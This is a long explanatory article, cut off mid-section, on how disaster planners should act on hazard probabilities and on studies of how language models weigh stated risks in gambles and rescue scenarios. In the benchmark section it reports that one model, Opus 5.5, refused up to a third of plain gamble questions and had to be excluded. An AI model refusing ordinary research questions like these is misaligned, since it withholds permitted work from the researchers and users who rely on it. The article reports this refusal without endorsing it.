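# How language models weigh a hazard when its stated likelihood changes

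## How should advice change when a hazard becomes more or less likely?

Disaster planners decide what a town, hospital or company will do about a hazard, which is an event that could cause harm, such as a flood, storm or earthquake. They consult forecasters and engineers, and can now also ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their written request, or prompt, usually includes the hazard's likelihood, and the model's advice may change when that number changes. We can only judge whether the change is a mistake if we know what the advice should have been. Decision theory and weather forecasting give a fairly settled answer for simple cases.

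A planner in a river town asks a language model about the same flood three times. The prompts differ only in the chance of the flood happening in the next three days, which is 2 per cent in the first, 10 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. The model might answer "keep watching the river", then "move the care-home residents today", then "clear the low streets", and all three answers can be correct. The flood would do the same damage in each case, but the effort is much less likely to be wasted when the flood is more likely. Giving the same advice each time can also be correct if the measure takes little enough effort. Testing the pumps, for example, makes sense at both 2 and 30 per cent.

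The stated probability is the likelihood that the planner writes into the prompt. Here it counts as low below 10 per cent and moderate between 10 and 50 per cent. Severity is how strong the event is if it happens, such as the height of the water when a river floods. The loss is the harm that follows, in money, injuries or lives. Probability multiplied by loss gives the expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 units has an expected loss of 2 units.

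### The action threshold

Suppose that protection costs *C* whether or not the flood comes, and that it prevents the whole of a loss *L*. A town that waits loses *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than the ratio *C/L*, called the action threshold.

Meteorologists know this as the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning system for weather forecasts, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) still uses it to judge forecasts of extreme rain six hours ahead. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply it to the fable. *C* is the value of the work the villagers abandon when they run up the hill, *L* is the value of the sheep they could lose, and the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds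 *C/L*. If the sheep are worth much more than an hour's work, he should shout even when a wolf is fairly unlikely.

Now let the river town's evacuation cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 20.

| Chance of flood | Average cost of waiting | Cost of evacuating | Cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | Waiting |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | Evacuating |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | Evacuating |

The threshold is 1 divided by 20, or 5 per cent. Advice to wait is right at 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, the town's expected loss from waiting is twice that from leaving, and at 30 per cent it is six times as much. Advice to wait at either level under-weights the hazard, meaning it gives the probability less influence on the decision than a stated standard requires, in this case expected loss. Someone who uses a different standard may reach a different verdict, so anyone who claims that advice under-weights a hazard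 has to state which standard they are using.

The probability at which a model's advice switches shows how heavily it weighs the harm. Suppose a model recommends waiting at every probability up to 50 per cent and evacuation above that. This policy would suit a town whose loss was twice the cost of leaving. Here the loss is twenty times the cost, so the advice in effect ignores nine-tenths of the harm. A model that recommends evacuation at 2 per cent makes the opposite error, because leaving costs 1 unit and avoids an average loss of only 0.4.

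The probability at which action is justified depends on the cost of protection and the loss it would prevent. If the evacuation had prevented a loss of only 5, the threshold would have been 20 per cent, and waiting at 10 per cent would have been sound. *GenCast* notes that users of the same forecast rightly act at different probabilities, some on a small chance of a severe event and others only once it is nearly certain. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, explains that a smaller chance justifies action when the loss is larger relative to the cost of protection. A planner who gives a model only the probability leaves it to guess both the cost and the loss.

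The rule can also be stated in terms of two mistakes. A false alarm is an evacuation with no flood, and a miss is a flood with no evacuation. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, set the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. A false alarm costs the river town 1 unit. A miss costs it 19, because the town loses 20 but saves the 1 it would have spent on leaving. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent, the same as in the first form. This second form is often easier to use, because residents who could not put a price on either mistake can often say how much worse one is than the other.

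The worse a flood would be, the less likely it needs to be to justify a warning. Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, illustrate this with an invented town. When the river passes 3 metres, it floods a causeway and disrupts traffic. Residents consider a missed flood about as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for a warning is a 50 per cent chance. Above 4 metres the primary school has to close, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold drops to 25 per cent. Above 6 metres the water cuts off a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a 20 per cent chance is enough for the highest warning.

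They also require, as a minimum of consistency, that a warning never weaken when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe, and they find that warning schemes in use today can break this rule. In their example, a scheme warns only when some category of severity reaches 10 per cent. A forecast that gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9 per cent chance each triggers no warning, although the total chance of trouble is 27 per cent. A forecast that gives moderate rain an 11 per cent chance and the other categories none does trigger one. The solution is to state the probability of rain at or above each level of severity. A planner's prompt should likewise state the minimum severity that a probability refers to, since "a 10 per cent chance of a flood" could mean wet cellars or a flooded high street.

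A planner who sets a low threshold has to expect many false alarms. If a town evacuates each time the chance of a flood is exactly 5 per cent, no flood will come nineteen times in twenty, but every evacuation will have been the right decision. For Atlantic hurricanes, *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* finds that if officials accept at most a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76 per cent of their evacuations will be needless, and for some places more than 90 per cent.

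Thresholds for real evacuations can be well below 5 per cent. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, Woo (2008) weighs the high expense of evacuating the region around a volcano against the potentially far greater harm from casualties if the order comes late or never. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* does this kind of calculation for the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand. With a human life valued at NZ$4.46 million, the threshold is about 0.3 per cent for a one-month evacuation and 0.8 per cent for a three-month one. With a life valued at NZ$1.8 million, the thresholds rise to about 0.7 and 2 per cent. So at a 1 per cent chance of volcanic impact, a three-month evacuation is justified at the higher valuation but not at the lower one.

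### What the threshold leaves out

The simple rule assumes that protection is complete, that the choice is made only once, and that one number captures everything that matters. Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn in *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* that, in real humanitarian work, this kind of calculation values a forecast accurately only if it includes key features of the situation. Because of some of those features, advice that looks like under-weighting can be good advice.

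Partial protection is the easiest to handle. An evacuation protects people but not their houses. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, adds a residual cost to its description of a user for roughly this reason. The formula should include only the loss that action would avoid, so the threshold rises as that loss shrinks. If leaving town prevents only 8 of the 20 units, the threshold becomes 1 divided by 8, or 12.5 per cent. Waiting is then correct at 10 per cent but still wrong at 30 per cent.

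Time matters too, because "wait" usually means "look again when the next forecast comes in". Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replace the single choice with one that recurs every six hours, with preparation growing more expensive as the storm approaches. Their amended rule is to prepare when *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting. In the river town at 10 per cent, *pL* is 2 and *C* is 1, so delay is right only if a better forecast is worth more than 1 unit. At 30 per cent it would have to be worth more than 5, which is hard to believe when the evacuation itself costs 1. For hurricanes threatening Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, estimated that planning around future forecasts would save up to 8 per cent compared with applying the simple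 rule afresh each time. That saving is a useful refinement, but it doesn't justify waiting in general.

Irreversible harm and fairness are harder to fit into the formula. Deaths, unlike damage to a bridge, cannot be undone, and the formula reflects this only if someone has set *L* high enough. The total also does not show who bears the loss. If two floods have the same expected loss, but one would hit owners of holiday homes and the other residents of a nursing home, a planner may reasonably act sooner on the second. A legal duty of care can require action regardless of the expected loss.

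The last omission is aversion to catastrophe. Choosing by expected loss is risk-neutral, which means it treats a certain loss of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 as equally bad. A risk-averse person prefers the certain loss. Lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that the chance of a catastrophe may be too small to cross the threshold for acting, yet the event could still ruin the client. For a town that could never recover from a loss of 20, accepting a certain loss of 1 to avoid a 2 per cent chance of it is defensible, much as buying house insurance is. Because risk aversion lowers the threshold, it can justify evacuating at 2 per cent but not staying put at 30 per cent.

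### The case for precaution, and its limits

Some people would go further and act on small chances as a matter of principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, grants that people sensibly buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts although an accident is unlikely, and that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can be worthwhile. Official versions of this principle differ in strength. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures outright and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

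Sunstein makes a good objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids any step that carries a risk of harm. Every option carries some risk, including the cautious one. Moving frail patients out of a hospital, for example, can kill some of them. The principle therefore forbids evacuating, staying, and everything in between, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein argues that people believe it guides them because they look at one danger and lose sight of the others. They are also prone to what he calls probability neglect, where they focus on how bad an outcome would be and stop asking how likely it is.

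One way philosophers have tried to make precaution more exact is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so a planner who followed it would make the same choice whether the hazard had a 2 per cent chance or a 30 per cent chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two options, one with outcomes worth 7 or 6 and the other with outcomes worth 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better even when the 5 has only a 1 per cent chance of occurring. The philosopher Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases in which, among other conditions, nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. The rule would then not apply to a planner who has a decent forecast. Stewart's *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* reports that it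 is still disputed whether precaution can serve as a coherent decision rule at all.

A milder principle still takes probability into account. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay prompted by public arguments over the dangers of AI, holds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is close to a verbal statement of the action threshold. If the river town's loss rises from 20 units to 2,000 and the cost stays at 1, the threshold falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. The gap between those two figures was a far bigger problem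 than any disagreement over where to set the threshold.

One worry is that anyone can forbid anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that the point is reasonable and replies that in practice people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. That does not tell a planner where to set the threshold for acting. The problem is less serious for a flood than for the end of the world, because a town has a finite number of houses and people. This limits the possible loss, so the threshold cannot fall below a certain likelihood.

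### What people do with small and moderate chances

Human choices follow none of these rules exactly. The best-known account of how they depart is prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, put forward as an alternative to the standard theory of rational choice. In it people multiply each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. The weights are generally lower than the probabilities, except when the probabilities are low. The curve that links the two is the probability weighting function, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave it this form for losses:

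$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

The exponent δ sets how far the curve bends. At δ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives a stated probability of 10 per cent a weight of about 0.17. At that value of δ, people give too much weight to probabilities below about 38 per cent and too little to those above it.

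Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts, to find the sure loss that felt as bad as each risky one. For a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, an average loss of $5, the median was a sure loss of $8. For an even chance of losing $100, an average loss of $50, it was $42. Most of the students were risk-averse about unlikely losses and risk-seeking about likely ones. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* attributes people's dread of rare accidents to the same pattern.

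A person with these habits would tend to evacuate too early at 2 per cent, by the standard of expected loss, and would show only a slight bias at 30 per cent. The prediction is weakest for very small probabilities, which Tversky and Kahneman caution that people may either greatly overweight or neglect altogether. The experiment also involved a small group and modest sums of money. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the same function to several language models and found that it described some models' choices poorly.

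Planners also have to divide budgets among several hazards, and people make a different mistake when they do this. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 people to split an imaginary $100 million among three possible catastrophes, any one of which would end humanity. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how far the money would reduce its likelihood. Since humanity has to survive all three, the best split maximises the product of the survival chances, which favours spending on the most threatening disaster. For example, if the chances of surviving two disasters are 4 and 40 per cent, raising the first to 9 per cent gives a 3.6 per cent chance of surviving both, while raising the second to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent.

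Participants spread the money too evenly. They responded fairly well to how much good the money would do in each place, but much less well to how likely each disaster was. Showing them the key ratio did not improve their answers.

A town should spend its money wherever each unit removes the most expected loss, which is not always on its most likely hazard. This rule applies because a town can survive a flood and still care a great deal about the next earthquake, so its losses add up instead of multiplying. Likelihood still counts because it affects how much risk the spending removes. A levee that halves a 30 per cent chance of flooding removes 15 percentage points of risk, while one that halves a 2 per cent chance removes one point.

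## Do models treat stated probabilities in gambles as people do?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have acquired the human habit of giving small chances of loss too much weight and large ones too little. Researchers have looked for this habit mainly with gambles, because a gamble states every probability and payoff. For example, a model might choose between a certain loss of $1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $20. The gamble loses $2 on average, so a model that prefers it accepts an average loss $1 larger than the certain one. Advice about a flood is harder to interpret because it can also depend on traffic, frail residents and legal duties, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of these led a model to recommend waiting.

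Experimenters measure how strong a preference is by offering a series of choices, raising the sure amount in steps until the model switches from the gamble to the sure thing. They call the switching point the certainty equivalent. An even chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing is worth 10 on average, so a risk-neutral model switches at 10 and a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount, such as 7.5. The risk-averse model may be giving a 50 per cent chance too little weight, or it may value the second ten tokens less than the first ten. To separate these explanations, researchers need choices at many different probabilities, to which they can fit a curve.

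### Does the human weighting curve fit?

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to test this with 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed to measure people's attitudes to risk. The stated probabilities were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. They presented each pair 256 times to five small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5), and a later revision added GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then fitted prospect theory to each model's choices. An exponent below 1 in the fitted weighting function means the model gives small chances too much weight, as people do, and an exponent above 1 means it gives them too little.

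The curve fit two of the seven models, Llama and the middle-sized Qwen, too poorly for their exponents to be meaningful. The exponents of the other five varied widely: 0.58 for Mistral, 0.81 for Gemini, 0.87 for the largest Qwen, 2.89 for GPT-5-Mini and 3.65 for the smallest Qwen. The human benchmark is 0.69. At Mistral's exponent, a stated probability of 10 per cent has a weight of about 0.19, nearly twice its face value. At GPT-5-Mini's, it has a weight of about 0.001, so the model would almost ignore the risk.

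Wang and colleagues got these figures by asking for quick, intuitive answers. They told the open models to reply without reasoning and forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini to calculate expected values. A planner would have no reason to impose either restriction. Some of the fitted values also look unreliable. GPT-5-Mini's estimated loss aversion is exactly 4.000, which seems to be the highest value the procedure allowed, and that makes its exponent less trustworthy too.

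The curve was unreliable when words replaced numbers. Wang and colleagues first offered each open model choices such as a 55 per cent chance of $100 or a "likely" chance of $100, to find the percentage that the model treated as equal to the word. They then rewrote the lotteries using the words closest to the original odds. If a model weighted chances consistently, its exponent should have stayed roughly the same. With words in both options, Mistral's rose from 0.58 to 1.33, which means it went from overweighting small chances to underweighting them. By Wang and colleagues' criteria, the curve now described the two models it had failed to describe before, but no longer described two of the three open models it had previously fitted.

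Some of this change in the exponent may come from imperfect matching between words and percentages. Llama treated "very unlikely" as about 31 per cent, so the words that stood in for probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent were closer to 26 and 74. Even so, an exponent that depends this much on the format of the question is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a flood forecast.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar curve to Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with its reasoning mode switched on. The curve was close to a straight line, which means the model took the stated odds almost at face value. The model also switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more.

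The model was less accurate under some prompts. When Tak and colleagues instructed it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, and the fitted curve assigned a low weight even to high chances of winning. When they hid the odds of one bet, the model strongly preferred a bet with known odds and the same expected value. All the gambles used to fit the curve offered gains, whereas a planner asks about losses.

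### Which models follow expected value?

Raw choices are easier to interpret than fitted curves, which are indirect evidence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with "economicus", an imaginary player who always takes the option with the better average payoff. Each faced the same three pairs of options, once as possible gains and once as possible losses.

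| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Some versions of the questions stated the odds as in the table. Others showed only a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the reader had to infer the odds. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. Planners see both forms. One report may give the yearly chance of a flood as 10 per cent, while another may list the floods of the past twenty years. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and varied how much explanation they asked for, making 324 questions for each model.

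The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their choices correlated with those of the imaginary maximiser at 0.86 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models, which answer directly (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). People's choices correlated at only 0.14, though Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

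Neither group behaved much like people. Claude Haiku came closest, at 0.42. Conversational models often changed their answer when the options swapped places or when a gain became a loss, and did so more than the human participants. Their errors therefore partly differ from human ones, so a planner cannot correct for them by assuming that a model overrates small risks as a person would.

The gap between the two groups widened when the odds had to be inferred from past payoffs. Conversational models' choices moved far away from those that maximise expected value and became more like people's. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, but most of the smaller open reasoning models moved a long way. The human participants instead moved closer to maximising expected value. A planner who pastes in a flood record may therefore get different advice from one who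 works out the percentage first, at least from a conversational or small model.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference between the groups. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version, which is no larger, behaved like the maximiser. Ge and colleagues found the same contrast in other pairs of open models.

The study by Ge and colleagues is much less informative about the weighting curve, because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine its shape. Two of the open reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-32B-Think, made almost identical choices when the odds were explicit, with a correlation of at least 0.98, yet their fitted exponents were 0.82 and 1.16. The first would turn a stated 10 per cent into a weight of 0.14 and the second into 0.07, so one model appears to overweight the risk and the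 other to underweight it. Ge and colleagues advise against treating such estimates as precise.

Later tests support the main result for bets with even odds. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models chose a gamble over a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of the gambles worth more than the sure amount and 3 per cent of those worth less. Grok 4.3 took 97 and 9 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84 and 11 per cent. The older GPT-4o-mini took 83 per cent of the better gambles but also 54 per cent of the worse ones.

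The most recent evidence is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in November. It covers nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compares several of them with their predecessors. In one basic task, models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount rises in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model, which gambles at 9 and stops gambling at 10, scores about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

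Mikaelson and colleagues ran this comparison with the models' built-in reasoning modes switched off, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the newer models' shift towards risk neutrality. The researchers suspect that newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value when the format makes it easy. In support of this, they found that earlier models came closer to neutrality when the prompt asked for reasoning or showed all the sure amounts together.

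*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite trend. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers, not more rational ones. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of six such questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. But none of the twelve models tested was a reasoning model, and the newest were from the generation of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The type of model explains most of the disagreement. Within that older generation, more capable models answered more like people, whereas models later trained to reason calculated their answers instead.

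### When the numbers come with a story

Planners rarely ask models about tokens, and a story around the same numbers can change a model's choice. In another early study, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each scenario offered a safe result, a 50 per cent chance of twice as much or a 25 per cent chance of four times as much, so all three options had the same expected value. Payne framed each scenario once as a possible gain and once as a possible loss, and collected 2,550 decisions.

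In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 107 times out of 125 when their team was behind, and once out of 125 when the scores were level. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, with more risk-taking when people face a loss. In a border dispute, the models chose the medium-risk option in 75 per cent of cases when they faced a loss and in 32 per cent when they had something to gain. The pattern reversed in a story about changing careers and barely appeared in one about a business merger. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, without a story, the effect disappeared.

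Payne's results seem to clash with those of Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models were little affected by whether a gamble involved gains or losses. The method is a better explanation than the type of model, because o3 is a reasoning model and it followed the championship pattern strongly. Payne's options all have the same expected value, so a model that calculates correctly still has no basis for choosing, and its choice depends on the story. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also found that ties bring out behaviour that calculation otherwise hides. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly consistent when one option was better, but took 28 per cent of the gambles that were exactly as good as the sure amount.

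The championship story also gives a sensible reason to take the risk. The losing team is 15 points behind with two minutes left and gains nothing by losing by slightly less, so a coach who tried the boldest play would not be misjudging a 25 per cent chance. Payne's experiment is good evidence that models respond to a story, but it only weakly supports the claim that they misweight moderate probabilities.

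The story around a gamble affects newer models' choices less. Mikaelson and colleagues placed even-odds gambles in 13 realistic settings, such as a choice between an experimental drought-resistant crop and a traditional one, and in eight versions of the token game. The setting noticeably shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of these 21 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It shifted their successors' choices in one, a decision about teachers' pensions. Most of the older models usually stated the expected value correctly, then gave the story as the reason for choosing something else.

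Claude Opus 5 is the exception among the new models, with strong risk aversion in six of the 13 realistic settings. In the pension case it calculated that the riskier fund would return more on average but still rejected it, on the grounds that teachers close to retirement could not make up a shortfall, and many trustees would agree. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious about the pensions, but they decided nearly every other setting by calculating expected value. This makes them predictable, but planners cannot count on them to add caution for deaths or other irreversible harm, so the prompt has to include that harm in the stated loss.

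Opus 5 was also less steady when the wording changed. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change. (Opus 5 has the largest spread of the four in the paper's figures, although the text calls it the most stable.) The next version, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. It refused up to a third of requests even for some gambles with no story.

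When the bad outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, cautious models stayed cautious however Mikaelson and colleagues rephrased the question. When the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as fewer trips, and the model had to judge how much that mattered, rewording the question moved the certainty equivalent several times as far. This finding is useful for disaster prompts.

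Some models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million and measured how much less than that average each model would accept as a sure amount. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted about 10 per cent less at $10 and 24 per cent less at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8 per cent, while those of Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3-8B hardly changed. Some models were also more careful with other people's winnings. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.8 when playing for a person, but GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. A planner who tests a model on small, abstract bets may therefore find it more cautious when the question concerns a whole town.

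### When models judge the risk themselves

Sometimes a model has to assess a danger without a stated probability before it can act. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026), Sun, Min and colleagues studied this situation with six models and 100 people. The participants flew a simulated drone through hidden winds, assigned patients to levels of urgency and divided money among investments. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how boldly to act. By comparing the two, Sun and colleagues could distinguish a model that misjudges a danger from one that recognizes and accepts it.

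Most of the models were consistent within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same category of action in over 99 per cent of the cases where it had reported a similar danger, while Grok 4 did so in 80 per cent. Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max kept the same order from most to least cautious across the three tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious of the six with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money.

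The perfect agreement among five models depends on leaving out the sixth, Grok 4. When it is included, the ranking for the drone task correlates with the other two rankings at only 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models. Sun and colleagues also report that the models cover a much narrower range of attitudes than people do, but six models would be unlikely to cover as wide a range as 100 people.

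For disaster planning, a model's overall caution matters less than how quickly it becomes more cautious as the danger rises. That rate determines how much its advice differs between a 2 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Sun and colleagues measured this rate and found that the models ranked differently from task to task, so a model that responds sharply to rising danger in a hospital may respond weakly to it in aviation.

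They describe models with lasting characters, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues describe most new models as simply calculating. Much of this difference probably comes from the method. The drone, hospital and investment tasks gave no explicit odds and payoffs to multiply, so the models' own dispositions could affect their choices more. Model type also contributes, since most of the six belong to an earlier generation than those in the November benchmark.

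### Small chances and moderate ones

The studies cover the range of probabilities very unevenly.

| Study | Lowest probability stated in a gamble |
|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 50% |
| Payne | 25% |
| Ge and colleagues | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% |
| Bini and colleagues | 0.1% |

The gambles do not show that current models generally under-weight risks with stated probabilities of 10 to 50 per cent. The evidence is strongest at exactly 50 per cent, where most recent models stay close to expected value and the exceptions tend to be cautious. There is less evidence nearer to 10 per cent. Reasoning models handled the choice between 10 and 20 per cent well in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, but that result comes from a single pair of gambles. Wang and colleagues estimated severe under-weighting for GPT-5-Mini when the model was not allowed to calculate. Conversational models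 are less reliable across this range, and their errors depend as much on the order and framing of the options as on the odds.

There is almost no evidence for probabilities below 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues used probabilities as low as 5 per cent to match words to numbers, but the lotteries to which they fitted the curve went no lower than 10 per cent. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their even-odds bets cannot show how models weight other probabilities, and they name very small chances of extreme outcomes as a case that safety research still needs to study. The St. Petersburg game, in which ever larger prizes come with ever smaller chances, does include probabilities below 10 per cent, but in its usual form its expected value is infinite, so expected value is an awkward standard for judging a choice.

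Bini and colleagues ran the only direct test, using a question from Kahneman and Tversky. The choice is between a 0.1 per cent chance of $5,000 and a sure $5, first as a gain and then as a loss. Both options are worth $5 on average. Most people take the gamble when they could win and pay the $5 when they could lose, much as they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. A consistently risk-averse player would choose the sure amount both times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all gave at least some answers that fitted neither pattern.

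In both of those patterns, the model pays $5 to avoid the possible loss. If Bini and colleagues sorted these answers as they did those to a similar question, then in the remaining answers the model must have kept the $5 and risked losing $5,000. That would be like declining fairly priced insurance against a rare disaster. The result is suggestive, but the models are old, and the two options have the same expected value, so running the risk is not a mistake by that standard.

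It is unclear whether newer models would do better with a 2 per cent flood. If they succeed at even odds because they multiply, they should also succeed at 2 per cent, since 0.02 times 20 is no harder to work out than 0.5 times 20. A direct test, which none of these experiments included, would offer a sure loss of 1 against a chance of losing 20, and lower that chance in steps from 30 per cent to 2 per cent. A model that follows expected value would switch from accepting the sure loss to gambling once the chance fell below 5 per cent.

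## Does advice in emergencies follow the stated likelihood of harm?

Gambles with tokens can show whether a model calculates correctly, but a planner needs to know whether it still does when lives are at stake. Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*. Eight models each played the incident commander in three invented disasters: an earthquake, a wildfire and a chemical spill.

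In the earthquake scenario, Sector A is the safer option, with 40 trapped residents and a 60 per cent chance of a successful rescue. Sector B usually has more residents but only a 40 per cent chance. Cohen and colleagues varied only the number of people in Sector B to find the tipping point, the number at which each model began to favour Sector B. A model that maximises the expected number of lives saved has a tipping point of 60, because 60 per cent of 40 and 40 per cent of 60 are both 24 lives. A risk-averse model has a higher tipping point.

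### Finding the tipping point

Cohen and colleagues used an adaptive binary search, in which each answer determines the next question. For each question, the model divides seven priority points between the two sectors. The researchers asked for points because they expected some models to refuse an outright choice about whom to save. Seven is odd, so the model cannot divide the points equally. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question 50 times in separate sessions and averaged the points for Sector B. An average above 3.5 counts as a preference for B.

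The search starts with 60 people in Sector B. It doubles the number if the model prefers A and halves it if the model prefers B, until it has found one number at which the model prefers A and a higher one at which the model prefers B. It then tests the midpoint, replaces one of the two numbers with it, and repeats until the two are at most five apart. It also stops if an average is exactly 3.5. A search that ends at 74 runs as follows.

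| Step | People in Sector B | Average saved in B | Model prefers | Tipping point lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 24 | A | above 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 48 | B | between 60 and 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 36 | B | between 60 and 90 |
| 4 | 75 | 30 | B | between 60 and 75 |
| 5 | 68 | 27.2 | A | between 68 and 75 |
| 6 | 72 | 28.8 | A | between 72 and 75 |

The midpoint of 72 and 75 is 73.5, which rounds to 74. With 72 people in Sector B, this model still chose to save 24 people on average instead of 28.8, so its caution led to almost five more deaths on average. A model that always chose the better average would normally end at 58 or 62, the closest values to 60 that the search tests.

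Nearly all the searches took between five and eight steps, or 250 to 400 questions. Testing a fixed list of values would have taken about 750 questions for the same precision, even if the researchers had known in advance where to look. The method assumes that if a model prefers B at one number, it also prefers B at every higher number, and none of the 48 searches contradicted this.

### How the eight models chose

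Each model went through two searches per disaster. In one, the prompt gave only the chances and the numbers of people. In the other, it also stated the average number of lives each option would save.

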